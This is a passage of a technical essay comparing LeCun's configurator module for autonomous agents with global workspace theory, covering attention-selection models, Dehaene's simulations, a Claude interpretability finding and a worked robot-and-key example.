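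Lafratta and colleagues compared five versions of the robot, running each nine times in each of two scenarios. In the first scenario, the robot had to avoid a dead end. The version that only reacted to what was in front of it drove in before turning away, while all four versions that planned avoided it. In the second, the robot had to overtake an obstacle to reach a target. The reactive version failed again. The simplest planner also failed, because every Task it simulated ended in a collision.

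The other three planners succeeded. All three could stop a drive early and turn before reaching an obstacle. One divided every drive into short steps and needed an average of 34 map entries and 62 milliseconds to plan. The version with the attention window divided a drive only after a simulated collision and needed 24 entries and 51 milliseconds. All the planning ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, within the 100 milliseconds between motor updates.

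These tests were small, with very few possible actions. Planning time rose almost in proportion to the number of simulated objects (correlation 0.96), and Lafratta and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to busy roads in its current form. The theory behind the Tasks also requires correcting each one from fresh sensor readings, but the robot carried out its plans with timed motor commands from the simulation.

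The Glasgow Configurator runs the simulation and does the search itself, whereas LeCun's configurator prepares a world model that predicts and an actor that searches. The robot shows that a supervising module can filter perception and switch goals on modest hardware. It does not show how a configurator could learn to do this, because people wrote all the robot's rules and gave it the final goal.

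### System M, a controller for learning

LeCun returned to the problem of a central controller in March 2026, this time with learning as the main subject. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) observe that engineers currently decide when an AI system learns, from which data and by which method. A child makes many of these choices without help, for example by watching someone use a toy and then trying it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik distinguish System A, which learns by observation, from System B, which learns by acting, and propose a System M that would switch between them.

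The proposed System M is a policy, π(aᵐ | sᵐ), that maps a meta-state sᵐ to a meta-action aᵐ. A meta-state summarizes the agent's condition. It can include the agent's prediction errors, its remaining energy, or whether something important is happening nearby, such as someone looking straight at it. A meta-action can connect or disconnect parts of the agent, switch a part between learning and use, give a part a target or an internal reward, or replay something from memory.

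For instance, if the nuts a robot was handling kept slipping in ways its world model hadn't predicted, the prediction error would rise. System M could then send the camera and touch data to train the world model. Once the predictions improved, it could switch the robot back to planning. Dupoux and colleagues give sleep as a biological example, in which the brain shuts off most sensory input and muscle output while memory and learning stay active.

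The design separates high-bandwidth data streams from low-bandwidth control streams. The data streams carry images, motor commands and learned representations between the senses, System A, System B and memory. The control streams carry reports to System M and commands from it. System M never processes the images or motor commands itself. Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the control plane of a computer network, which determines where data should go while other equipment moves it.

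Like System M, LeCun's configurator can route signals, and the targets and rewards that System M supplies resemble the weights on his cost module. But the configurator prepares an agent for a particular task, whereas System M selects a mode of operation, such as exploring, planning or learning from memory. An agent could need both. For example, System M might switch the agent to planning, and a configurator might then set up its modules for fastening a nut.

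Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's core rules, a table specifying when to explore, plan or act, stay fixed throughout the agent's life. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but argue that fixed rules can still allow new methods. If System M always directs attention to what a teacher points at, the agent can learn a new method from the teacher without any change to System M.

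The fixed rules would have to come from somewhere, and the proposal is to evolve them. During one simulated life, the two learning systems change while M stays the same:

A[i+1], B[i+1] = Update(M, A[i], B[i], environment)

At the end of that life, a hand-written fitness function scores how the agent did. An outer process uses the scores from many lives to improve M and the starting points of A and B. This would avoid a problem with training LeCun's configurator, which could lower the agent's cost by turning the cost terms down. System M couldn't improve its score this way, because the score comes from outside the agent. But the method requires an enormous amount of computation. Each life provides only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect the method to need millions of lives.

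The paper describes the design as a blueprint that needs substantial further work, and fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks as probably decades away. It contains no implementation or experiment.

Their paper also says that LeCun's architecture allows flexible specification of tasks "through a configurator", and then that architectures based on global workspace theory also aim at flexibility but are at an early stage. It treats the two as separate attempts at flexibility and doesn't compare them. Two sentences in a paper about learning are weak evidence of what LeCun thinks about their relationship, but he doesn't equate them there.

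### How much of the configurator exists

No published system appears to have a learned configurator that acts on several modules and sets its own subgoals. ConfigWM learns to use a setting but doesn't choose it, and the Glasgow robot chooses its intermediate goals by rules it didn't learn. This is tentative, because such a system may exist under another name.

Dupoux and colleagues similarly wrote in March 2026 that AI still lacked a unified controller of the broader kind they describe. They did find working parts of one, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy learns to turn lower-level skills on and off. That policy could be seen as a learned configurator for the actor alone, since it doesn't adjust perception or the world model to suit the chosen skill. Hamrick and colleagues built a controller in 2017 that learned how much to simulate before acting.

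*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he talks at length about world models and planning but never mentions a configurator. He does touch on one job it might do, choosing the level of a hierarchical world model that suits a given problem, but he says that decision "is a different story".

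The interview is mainly about AI in science, so his silence about the configurator doesn't mean he has given up on it. His company may also be working on one without having said so. According to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz that relays a TechCrunch article, co-founder Michael Rabbat says the company is still researching and building, and it has disclosed no product plans or timetable.

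## How does attention decide what enters a global workspace?

In global workspace theory, attention favours some outputs of the specialised processes over others, and the favoured outputs enter the workspace. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache called attention a prerequisite of consciousness. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, a paper comparing the theory with two others, criticises the standard version for giving no insight into how outputs compete for access to the workspace.

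Baars suggested that signals compete to enter the workspace by their level of activation, and that several specialist processors can boost the same signal. A message also needs a positive response from the specialists that receive it, or it won't stay in the workspace. This would explain why people stop noticing a steady hum, which soon gives the specialists no new information. These suggestions don't amount to a programmable rule. Later researchers have supplied several such rules, but they disagree on whether the competition needs a controller.

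### One round of selection

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) describes how to build a workspace from existing kinds of neural network, and its proposal is the easiest to write as an algorithm. Each specialised module, such as one for vision or movement, encodes its inputs as a list of numbers. The workspace is another such list, about as long as one module's or somewhat longer, but much shorter than all of them together. The modules' outputs can't all fit, so attention has to select which ones enter.

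VanRullen and Kanai borrow queries and keys from transformers. In their scheme, the query comes from the workspace and the keys from the modules. If we add a separate number for the strength of a stimulus, one round goes as follows.

1. Each module i produces an output z_i, a key k_i that indicates what the output is about, and a strength b_i, which is high for intense or surprising inputs.
2. The workspace, whose state w[t] includes a representation of the current task, produces a query q = Q(w[t]).
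3. Each output receives a score, a_i = q · k_i + b_i. The product q · k_i is high when the key fits the query.
4. The module with the highest score, or the top few, connects to the workspace, which copies its output.
5. The workspace broadcasts the copy by translating it into the format of every other module.
6. The new content changes the workspace's state to w[t+1]. This produces a new query, and the next round begins.

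The sum in step 3 is a simplification. In VanRullen and Kanai's account, very strong or surprising inputs have a "master key" that lets them enter the workspace regardless of the query. In the sum, a large enough b_i has the same effect.

Suppose that three specialists have output for the workspace while the robot is at its bench. In round 1, the workspace holds the goal of finding the nut, so its query matches shapes. The output about the nut is selected, and the nut's position enters the workspace. The query then changes to match touch, because the robot next has to find out whether its gripper has reached the nut.

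| Specialist's output | Strength | Fit, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Fit, round 2 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: a nut near the screw | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Motion: a blinking lamp | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Touch: metal against the gripper | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The strengths are the same in both rounds, so only the change in the workspace explains the different winner. Without a query, the lamp would win both times. It would also win both times if it burst and its strength rose to 4, which is probably the right result.

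An ordinary transformer layer would turn the scores of round 1 into weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 and blend all three outputs, so a quarter of the result would come from the lamp. A workspace has to leave the lamp out, so using the transformer's formula for scores isn't enough. It also needs a step that excludes the losing outputs.

In VanRullen and Kanai's design, the workspace keeps an internal copy for each module. A translated broadcast always reaches that copy, but it changes the module itself only if the module is connected at the time. When the word "nut" enters the workspace, for example, a picture of a nut becomes available in the visual format, but the visual network produces the picture only if it is connected. The task can also connect some modules in advance. A stimulus in a connected module enters the workspace at once, while one in a disconnected module must first attract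 attention through its key or its strength.

The keys and queries would have to be learned, but VanRullen and Kanai list the training objective among their open questions, which leaves a large gap in the plan. They also leave the attention system out of their diagram of a stimulus moving through the workspace. LeCun's configurator has a similar gap.

Researchers also disagree about how many outputs can win at once. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) says that only one coalition of processors feeds the workspace at any moment. A coalition can have many members, so processors for shape, colour and touch could all contribute to one representation of a cold steel nut. Two unrelated representations, such as the nut and the plot of a film, would have to take turns.

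### Gates in the first simulation

*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) presented a working version of this competition much earlier. It attaches five kinds of specialised system to the workspace. Perceptual systems report the present state of the world, and long-term memory supplies past events. Motor systems prepare actions, including speech. Evaluation systems attach a positive or negative value to what is in the workspace and help keep it there or remove it. Attention systems let the workspace change what it amplifies without changing outward behaviour, as when someone looks at one person in a room and listens to another. In a later version of the diagram, Dehaene and colleagues label the five as present, past, future, value and focusing.

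Attention is one of the specialist processors, but it doesn't do all the selecting. Every connection from the workspace down to a processor can strengthen or weaken that processor's signal. Dehaene and colleagues give areas of the parietal lobe a particular role only in attention to locations in the visual field.

The downward connections work as gates. Each excitatory unit in a processor, meaning a unit that tends to activate the units it connects to, has an activity S given by

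S = sigmoid(A × F(D))

A is the ordinary input that gives the unit its function, and D is the input from higher levels such as the workspace. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. F is a multiplier that approaches 0 when D is very negative, equals 1 when D is 0, and approaches 2 when D is very positive, so the workspace can weaken a signal, leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

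The paper doesn't give an exact formula for F, so this example uses F(D) = 2/(1 + exp(−D)), which has these properties. Suppose the word "red" is printed in green ink, as in the Stroop task. Reading is the more practised skill, so let the word unit have an input of 2 and the colour unit an input of 1. With no signal from the workspace, their activities are 0.88 and 0.73, and the word wins. If the workspace sends +2 to the colour unit and −2 to the word unit, the multipliers are 1.76 for colour and 0.24 for the word. The activities become 0.85 and 0.62, and colour wins.

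The workspace therefore sends settings to the processors. The number +2 doesn't describe the ink's colour, and would be the same if the ink were blue instead of green. Selection in the first simulated workspace uses the same kind of signal that LeCun's configurator sends.

### Learning what to select

The simulation also had to learn which gates to open. Dehaene and colleagues gave their network four units each for colour words, ink colours and spoken responses. Direct connections led from each word and each colour to its name, and those from words were stronger. The network first performed routine tasks without the workspace. After trial 20, without warning, it had to name the ink colour of a word that named a different colour.

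At first the model kept reading the words and answered incorrectly. Each error raised its vigilance (V), which makes workspace units more active. An error adds half the distance between V and 1, while a correct answer removes only a tenth of V. If V is 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and it then takes about ten correct answers to return to 0.2.

High vigilance set off changing patterns of activity among the workspace units. An error temporarily weakened the connections sustaining the current pattern, so that another could replace it, while a correct answer strengthened them. After about 30 trials, the network settled on a pattern that amplified colours, suppressed words and kept itself active between trials. With different starting connections, the search took 5 to 50 trials but always ended in a pattern of this kind.

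With more practice, the direct connections from colours to names strengthened and those from words weakened. Eventually the network could name the ink colour without any workspace activity, much as LeCun's agent can train a policy to take over a task it once handled by planning.

The network had no built-in unit for the rule "name the ink", which Dehaene and colleagues present as an advance over earlier models of the task. It also had no separate attention system. The simulation consisted of inputs, processors, workspace units, vigilance and reward, and the ability to select the right input developed in the connections among them. But the experimenters, not the network, chose which task it learned by deciding which answers earned a reward.

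It is less clear what the workspace represented. Its active pattern stayed much the same from trial to trial while the colours changed, so it seems to have encoded something like "colour, not word" rather than a particular colour. The colour could reach the naming units through the direct connections once the gates favoured it. On this reading, the simulated workspace resembles a configurator more than a broadcaster, because it prepared the processors for a task while the content passed directly from one processor to another.

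The workspace did more in one condition, when the network had to answer after the stimulus had gone. Even plain colour naming then needed workspace activity. The workspace and processor units excited each other, which kept the colour active during the delay. Dehaene and colleagues say the simulation doesn't aim to describe a conscious workspace fully. In their general theory, contents that enter the workspace become available to all five kinds of system, which a network with twelve input and response units can hardly show.

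### What attention has to respond to

A selection rule can be as simple as always admitting the brightest object in a robot's view. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues addressed whether such a rule would count as attention in global workspace theory. They turned several theories of consciousness into lists of indicator properties, which are features to look for in an AI system. Four of these properties come from global workspace theory.

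A system with a global workspace needs several specialised modules that can work in parallel, and a workspace of limited capacity, "entailing a bottleneck in information flow and a selective attention mechanism". The information in the workspace has to be available to all modules. The system also needs "state-dependent attention", which lets it use the workspace to "query modules in succession to perform complex tasks".

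The robot that admits the brightest object to its workspace could have selective attention, but that attention wouldn't be state-dependent, because the robot would look at the lamp however much it already knew about it. With state-dependent attention, the robot can use what it has just learned to decide where to look next. It can find the nut, use the nut's position to check the gripper, and then use the result of that check to look for the thread.

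Having a goal isn't enough to meet this condition either. ConfigWM's text query determines which object the model favours, but doesn't change in response to what the model perceives.

Butlin and Long returned to the subject with a group that includes VanRullen and Kanai. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the indicators as evidence that should inform how strongly one believes that a particular system is conscious. On this view, lacking state-dependent attention would make a robot a weaker candidate for consciousness without necessarily settling the matter.

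*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) gives conditions meant to settle whether a system is conscious, at least for someone who accepts global workspace theory. Representations from the modules must compete to pass through a bottleneck into the workspace, a process the paper calls uptake. The outcome must depend on both activity in the modules (bottom-up attention) and the state of the workspace (top-down attention). The workspace must also maintain and manipulate what it takes up, and broadcast the results to enough of the modules.

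Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument for requiring both bottom-up and top-down attention on what consciousness is useful for. An agent has to sort important information from unimportant information, so its modules must be able to signal that something matters. It also has to keep its view of the world coherent, coordinate its modules and correct its errors, which requires the current contents of the workspace to influence what enters next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit, however, that they have only weak intuitions about whether a conscious system would stop being conscious if it lost its top-down attention.

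They are more confident that two of Butlin and colleagues' conditions are too strict. Human working memory holds about seven items at most. If someone's working memory grew to hold ten thousand, they argue, she would become "superconscious" rather than unconscious, so a small capacity can't be essential. They also argue that adding a module that sends information to the workspace but receives none back wouldn't make a person unconscious, so the broadcast doesn't have to reach every module.

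The thought experiment about memory may show that consciousness is compatible with a workspace of ten thousand items, but a workspace that size would still leave items out if the modules produced a million. Attention requires only that the workspace hold less than the modules produce, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini keep this requirement in their bottleneck condition.

They also describe a competition that a programmer could add to a language agent, a program that stores its observations, beliefs and plans as text and processes them with a language model. At regular intervals, a function picks 50 items for the workspace. Ten places go to the most salient perceptions. Beliefs, desires and plans compete for the other forty by a weighted combination of importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. If the workspace should have a fixed size, a second function can rank the new items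 together with the old contents and keep the best 50.

This function is a set of sorting rules, so it needs no intelligent controller. But its top-down attention is weak where the robot would need it most. The function picks the ten perceptions by the salience that the perception module gives them, and uses relevance to the current situation only to fill the other forty places. If the nut slipped with a faint scrape while ten more salient things were happening, the scrape wouldn't get in unless the perception module already rated scrapes highly. To change that, the workspace would have to influence the module's ratings, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's description doesn't include such an influence.

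They also report a proposal by Juliani and colleagues in which attention affects both which representations enter the workspace and which information goes back to which modules. A controller that only routed information outwards would perform only the second of these functions.

### Is a separate controller needed?

The homunculus objection, from the Latin for "little man", applies to a theory in which a central selector reads the outputs of all the specialists and picks the most useful one. To judge what was useful, the selector would have to understand a slipping nut, a blinking lamp and a spoken instruction. It would need perception, memory and goals of its own, and something inside it would have to select among those. The theory would therefore explain how a mind chooses by putting a smaller mind inside it, which would need explaining in the same way.

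The objection does not apply to the algorithm at the start of this section, because multiplying a query by a key requires no understanding. The algorithm still brings all the scores together in one place, though, and even that may not be necessary.

*Consciousness*, Maia and Cleeremans's 2005 review of computer models of the brain, describes biased competition, in which representations inhibit one another directly. Each active group of neurons suppresses its rivals, and the winning group determines what the person is conscious of. Signals from elsewhere, notably the prefrontal cortex, can strengthen one competitor but don't determine the winner, because a strong enough stimulus can still beat the one they support.

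One of the models in the review performs a simple memory task in which letters appear one at a time. The correct response is the left button for an X that follows an A, and the right button for everything else.

When an A appears, the model presses right. The A also activates a prefrontal unit that stands for "left if X comes next", and this unit stays active after the A is gone. When an X appears, it activates two competing units, one for each button. The prefrontal unit supports the left one, which wins. If another letter had come before the X, a different prefrontal unit would have supported the right button.

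In this model, the prefrontal unit holds a memory of the A, and through its connections, that memory changes how another area responds to the X. No part of the model selects among the alternatives. The same activity is both a content of working memory and a setting for the area it connects to.

The workspace's current contents can influence what enters next, even without a goal. Maia and Cleeremans describe a later model by Dehaene and colleagues of the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two stimuli if it comes soon after the first. In the model, the first stimulus stays active for a while at the higher levels of processing and inhibits the second. Nothing in the model represents a task, so Maia and Cleeremans think it lacks an important component, though they note that Dehaene and colleagues included top-down attention in other work.

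They conclude from models like these that attention, working memory, cognitive control and consciousness aren't separate functions with separate brain systems. They think "Does attention come before consciousness?" is the wrong question, because both terms describe parts of one competition. They also doubt that the brain has modules as self-contained as Dehaene proposes, because its areas are densely connected in both directions.

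If they are right, nothing in the brain corresponds to a separate configurator. But their account still gives the prefrontal cortex a special job. It can hold a representation despite distractions, so it can maintain a bias for as long as a task lasts, while other areas lose theirs when the next stimulus arrives. This is close to what LeCun had in mind when he compared the configurator to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

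An account of attention must also explain what determines when the prefrontal cortex updates what it holds, and this may seem to require a homunculus again. In the models, the basal ganglia or the chemical messenger dopamine controls a gate that allows updates, and the more complex versions learn when to open it. The explanation ends with learned connections, which don't need to understand anything. Like the 1998 simulation, in which the experimenters chose the rewards, these models don't explain where the goal of the learning comes from.

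Lenore and Manuel Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model from theoretical computer science, has no central executive. Each processor submits a small piece of information, called a chunk, and gives it a weight. The chunks compete in a knockout tournament, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all processors.

The tournament is random, but each chunk's overall chance of winning equals its share of the total weight. Suppose the chunks are a nut with a weight of 4, a washer with 2, the lamp with 3 and a slipping sensation with 1. In each match, a chunk's chance of winning is its share of the combined weight, and the winner takes the combined weight into the next match. The nut beats the washer with a probability of 4/6 and goes on with a weight of 6. The winner of the other match goes on with a weight of 4, so the nut then wins the final with a probability of 6/10. Its overall chance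 is 4/6 × 6/10 = 0.4, which is its share of the original total of 10. The same holds for every chunk and every possible pairing, so the matches don't have to be arranged fairly.

The tournament selects chunks only by their weights, so it does not itself favour information about the nut when the robot is looking for one. The vision processor has to have received the goal in an earlier broadcast and raised the weight of its own chunk. That satisfies the demand for top-down influence, but only if the processors learn to respond to broadcasts in the right way.

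Selection can work with a dedicated attention system, a lasting bias from one region, or no controller, so global workspace theory doesn't require a configurator. But one that held the task and biased the competition would fit several of these models.

### Selection in a language model

All the workspaces described so far come from people who set out to model one. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported workspace-like representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that nobody had designed to have them. Dehaene and Naccache explain the finding and compare it with their own theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

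Gurnee and colleagues looked for what the model was ready to report. For each layer, they measured how strongly an internal pattern of activity influences the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. Averaging picks out patterns that the model could put into words in general, rather than those that affect the output only in one situation. They call the set of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives used in the measurement. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer.

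The researchers defined the J-space only by what the model can report, but it also carried intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

What enters the workspace depends on the task. A language model counts the characters in a line of text to predict where the line will end. This count normally stays out of the J-space, but it enters if the model is explicitly asked about it. Information used in automatic processing thus becomes generally available when the model needs it, which looks very much like top-down selection.

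Entry into the workspace also affects what the model can do. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish text and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model identified the text's language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But it continued the text in Spanish. The routine process that continues a text used information about the language from outside the J-space.

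In another test, a passage implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the pattern for France from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The model needed the obvious answer in its workspace to avoid giving it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back a habitual response, an ability the 1998 Stroop simulation also had to learn.

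The competition for entry is less well established. The J-space can contain about 25 concepts at once, far more than the three or four items that Dehaene and Naccache give for human working memory. In later analyses, many of these concepts appeared to be facets of the same idea, and the estimated number of distinct ideas was one or two per layer and about six in total. When the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers soon settled on one reading. Holding a concept in mind also made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache take this as evidence of limited capacity, but not yet as proof that the limits resemble human ones.

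The human workspace keeps its contents active through loops of neurons that excite one another, whereas within one step of a transformer, signals only move forward from layer to layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may serve as successive moments, and that the words the model has already produced give it a slower loop.

Their commentary is not independent. The results could support their own theory, they suggested some of the experiments while Anthropic's report was still being revised, and they used a Claude model to help with their first draft. Even so, they list the missing evidence in some detail, and the swapping experiments show cause and effect, which most recordings from human brains can't.

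Anthropic's engineers didn't build in a division between modules and workspace, or a part that decides what enters the workspace. Training produced the division, and Dehaene and Naccache think it did so because the division is useful for flexible planning. This suggests that the model has no controller but doesn't prove it, since training could also have produced a group of circuits that specialises in moving information into the J-space. The experiments that Dehaene and Naccache describe show what enters the J-space and what it does there, but they don't trace which circuits admit the character count when a task requires it.

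## Does the configurator direct attention according to the agent's current state?

LeCun leaves open whether the configurator directs attention according to the agent's current state, because he doesn't settle when the configurator acts. The best-supported reading is that it acts each time the agent moves on to a new subgoal. Whether this counts as state-dependent attention depends on how the configurator picks the next subgoal, which he leaves for future work.

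State-dependent attention has three requirements. What a system attends to must depend on what it currently represents (dependence) and must change as those representations change (renewal). These changes must also let the system consult its modules one after another, with each result shaping the next query (consultation).

A system can meet some of these requirements without the others. A camera that sets its exposure from the light when it is switched on and keeps that setting all day has dependence but no renewal. A security camera that turns towards whatever moved last has dependence and renewal but no consultation, because it never uses one finding to work out where to look for another. An agent without a workspace could still meet all three requirements, because the representations that guide attention can be inside a module.

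### Opening a locked box with a workspace

Suppose a robot has to open a locked box. It last saw the key in a drawer, but someone has since moved the key to a jar. If the robot has a workspace like the one VanRullen and Kanai propose, the workspace's current contents produce a query that determines which module connects next.

1. The robot pulls at the lid. The touch module's output, that the lid won't move, enters the workspace.
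2. The goal and the stuck lid together produce a query that matches long-term memory, which supplies the fact that this box needs a key.
3. The missing key produces a query about places, and memory supplies the drawer.
4. The robot opens the drawer. The query now matches small metal shapes, but vision finds none.
5. The empty drawer enters the workspace and changes the query again. Memory supplies the jar, where the robot has found small objects before.
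6. Vision finds the key in the jar. Its position enters the workspace, the motor module uses it to pick up the key, and the next query goes to touch, to check that the key fits the lock.

The goal stays the same throughout. The robot goes back to memory after step 4 because of what it has just seen. If it had seen a key in the drawer, it would have gone straight to step 6.

Global workspace theory calls for attention to depend on the agent's current state, but VanRullen and Kanai haven't shown how to train a system to do this. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes a much simpler loop of this kind in a simulated wheeled robot with a narrow field of view. The robot faces a green cylinder and can't see the red one to its right or the blue one to its left.

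The robot's trained reaction to green is to turn right, but a veto holds back every action until its score is high enough. Meanwhile, the image of the green cylinder enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to several areas that predict what the robot would see after each action. The prediction for turning right is an image of a red cylinder, which replaces the green one in the workspace. Red activates "punish" neurons, which lower the score for turning right until turning left scores higher. The workspace then reloads the green image, and this time the prediction is a blue cylinder. Blue activates "reward" neurons, the score for turning left passes the threshold, and the robot turns left. This took 23 update cycles, or about 17 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

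Shanahan's robot plans with parts much like those in LeCun's agent: one proposes actions, one predicts their results and one evaluates the predictions. But the robot has no module that sets up the others for a task. Each image in the workspace activates the areas that have learned an association with it, while the rest become inactive. Even with no input from the camera, the workspace moved from one stable image to another, with a burst of competition in between.

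The robot therefore meets the requirements of dependence and renewal. It also meets the requirement of consultation in a very limited way, since it tries out another action when it predicts a bad outcome. But Shanahan's training script supplied every association in advance, so the robot would never find a key in a jar unless the script had linked the two. It could also backtrack only crudely.

### The same search in an objective-driven agent

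LeCun's agent could find the key too, and most of the work would fall to modules other than the configurator.

1. The configurator prepares perception, the world model, the cost module and the actor for opening the box.
2. Perception estimates the current state, which includes a closed lid. The actor tries out plans that pull at the lid, the world model predicts that it will stay shut, and the cost stays high.
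3. The upper level of the planner searches for conditions that would lead to an open box. It arrives at "key in the gripper", followed by "key turned in the lock".
4. The world model sends a query about the key to the short-term memory, which returns the drawer.
5. The lower level plans a movement to the drawer. The robot carries out the first action, perceives the result and plans again.
6. The drawer turns out to be empty. The world model samples other places where the key might be, and the actor plans a movement to the likeliest one, the jar.

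LeCun gives a similar example about commuting. Getting to work breaks down into driving to the station and catching a train, then into smaller steps such as walking to the door, and eventually into muscle movements. The traveller can't decide on those movements until they meet the actual obstacles and traffic lights. LeCun explains this with a world model that has several levels of detail, and doesn't mention the configurator.

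In the list above, the configurator acts only in step 1. LeCun's text allows it to act more often and can be read in three ways.

### Three readings of when the configurator acts

The case for configuring once per task rests on LeCun's definition of the configurator: "given a task to be executed, it pre-configures" the other modules. On this reading, the configurator chooses the settings for a task before the agent starts work on it. Shen and colleagues' ConfigWM works this way, using one query for the whole attempt, although it plans again from each new image.

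On this reading, the configurator can direct attention according to the agent's current state only at the start. For example, it might prepare perception differently if the box is in a dark room. After that, its settings stay the same whatever the robot finds, which could make the search harder. Settings that prime perception for boxes and locks might leave out a small key in a jar, while settings broad enough to cover every object the robot might need would hardly prime perception at all.

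The best-supported reading is that the configurator configures the agent once for each subgoal. LeCun writes that the weights on the cost module let the agent "focus on different subgoals at different times". In his list of what the design is missing, he also expects the configurator to identify "sequences of subgoals" and configure the agent for each in turn.

The robot could then have one group of settings for finding the key and another for unlocking the box. Once the key is in the gripper, perception could switch from detecting small metal objects to locating the keyhole exactly. The configurator would therefore renew the settings, but only when the subgoal changes. When the robot moves on from the empty drawer to the jar, the subgoal is still to find the key, so the settings don't have to change.

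There is less direct support for the idea that the configurator continuously updates its settings. LeCun writes that it takes input from all the other modules, which would be a natural design if it had to keep track of them. These inputs show only that its settings can depend on the agent's state, because a configurator that acted just once would also need some information about that state. He also describes the modules as configurable "on the fly", and the world model as configured for "the situation at hand", which could change at any moment.

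The best evidence for this reading is LeCun's suggestion that the configurator could use earlier predictions to bias which futures the world model samples. If it does this as each prediction comes in, it acts many times within a single round of planning. But LeCun offers this as only one option for one part of the world model, so it is weak evidence that the configurator continuously adjusts everything else.

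| Reading | Dependence | Renewal | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per task | At the start only | No | No |
| Once per subgoal | When the subgoal changes | When the subgoal changes | If results determine the next subgoal |
| Continuously | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not guaranteed |

The last row assumes that a continuous configurator uses its inputs. Even if it does, frequent updates don't guarantee consultation. A configurator could adjust perception thousands of times an hour as the image blurred and cleared, without ever using the empty drawer to decide that the robot should try the jar. It would have to learn to use the empty drawer this way.

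### Inside one round of planning

In LeCun's agent, some of the succession that the workspace provides happens without the configurator. During planning, each plan's score affects what the actor tries next, much as the red cylinder led Shanahan's robot to try turning left.

But the actor, the world model and the cost module always take part in the same order. If a plan to pull at the lid scores badly, the next plan still goes to the world model and then to the cost module. In the workspace, the current contents determine which module comes next as well as what it receives. The stuck lid and the empty drawer each lead to a query to memory, whereas finding the key leads to a query to touch.

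The short-term memory comes closer to this. Its entry for each object has a value and a label. (Engineers call the label a "key", which would be confusing here.) The world model sends a query, and the memory scores how well each label matches it. With m for these scores, one of LeCun's suggested formulas gives entry j the weight

c_j = exp(m_j) / (γ + sum of exp(m_k) over all entries)

where γ is a positive constant. The memory multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

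Suppose the robot's memory has entries for the key, the box and the drawer. A query about the key might score 3 on the key's label and 0 on the other two. With γ = 1, the key's entry gets a weight of 0.87, so the memory mostly returns that entry's content, which is that the key is in the drawer.

If the robot had never seen the key, its memory would have no entry for it. The labels for the box and the drawer might then score −3 each, and their weights would be only about 0.05. Without γ, the weights would be 0.5 each, and the memory would return a useless blend of box and drawer. The constant lets the agent distinguish a key in a known place from a key it knows nothing about. LeCun suggests that the memory could create a new entry when the match is poor.

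The memory also changes with what the robot finds. One of LeCun's update rules replaces an old value v with cr + (1 − c)v, where r is the new information and c is the weight. When the robot finds the drawer empty, a weight of 0.87 leaves 13% of the old location in the key's entry. The next query about the key then returns a different value, which the world model can use for its next predictions.

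The world model's attention to memory depends on the agent's current state and can support a chain of queries. It selects entries within a single memory rather than choosing among modules. Because the world model directs this attention, it could count as state-dependent attention in the agent without being attributed to the configurator.

LeCun also describes attention as a way for an agent to gather data for learning. For example, it might move its focus around a wide-angle video without affecting the scene. He suggests that intrinsic motivation could drive attention towards situations where the world model's predictions are currently inexact or uncertain. This attention would change as the model improved, but its source would again be the agent's built-in drives. The configurator could strengthen or weaken those drives by changing the weights on the intrinsic cost, while the agent's current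 uncertainty would determine where to look.

### Are successive subgoals a series of queries?

A configurator that sets subgoals arguably already consults modules in succession. If it gives the critic a token for "key in the gripper", the token works like a question and the energy the critic computes works like an answer. When the energy is low enough, the configurator can replace the token with one for "key in the lock", which works like a second question.

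This argument shows that a controller can get information from modules in sequence by changing their settings, without having to copy their outputs into a workspace. Whether sending such settings also counts as selecting contents is a separate question.

The argument is weaker on whether the result of one query affects what the configurator queries next. One test would be to compare two runs that are identical until the robot opens the drawer, which contains the key in one run and is empty in the other. If the configurator's next settings differ because of what the robot found, the result has affected the next query. If the configurator moves to the next item on a list, or waits until the current item is finished, the order was fixed in advance and the results affect only the timing.

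LeCun's phrase "sequences of subgoals" suggests a list. Such a list can work well if it is abstract enough. "Find the key, unlock the box, lift the lid" is a good plan wherever the key is, but the actor and the world model then have to do the searching within the first subgoal. The more abstract the list is, the more likely it is to remain usable when something unexpected happens, and the less the configurator has to respond. A detailed list that began with "take the key from the drawer" would fail if the drawer were empty, unless the configurator could revise it.

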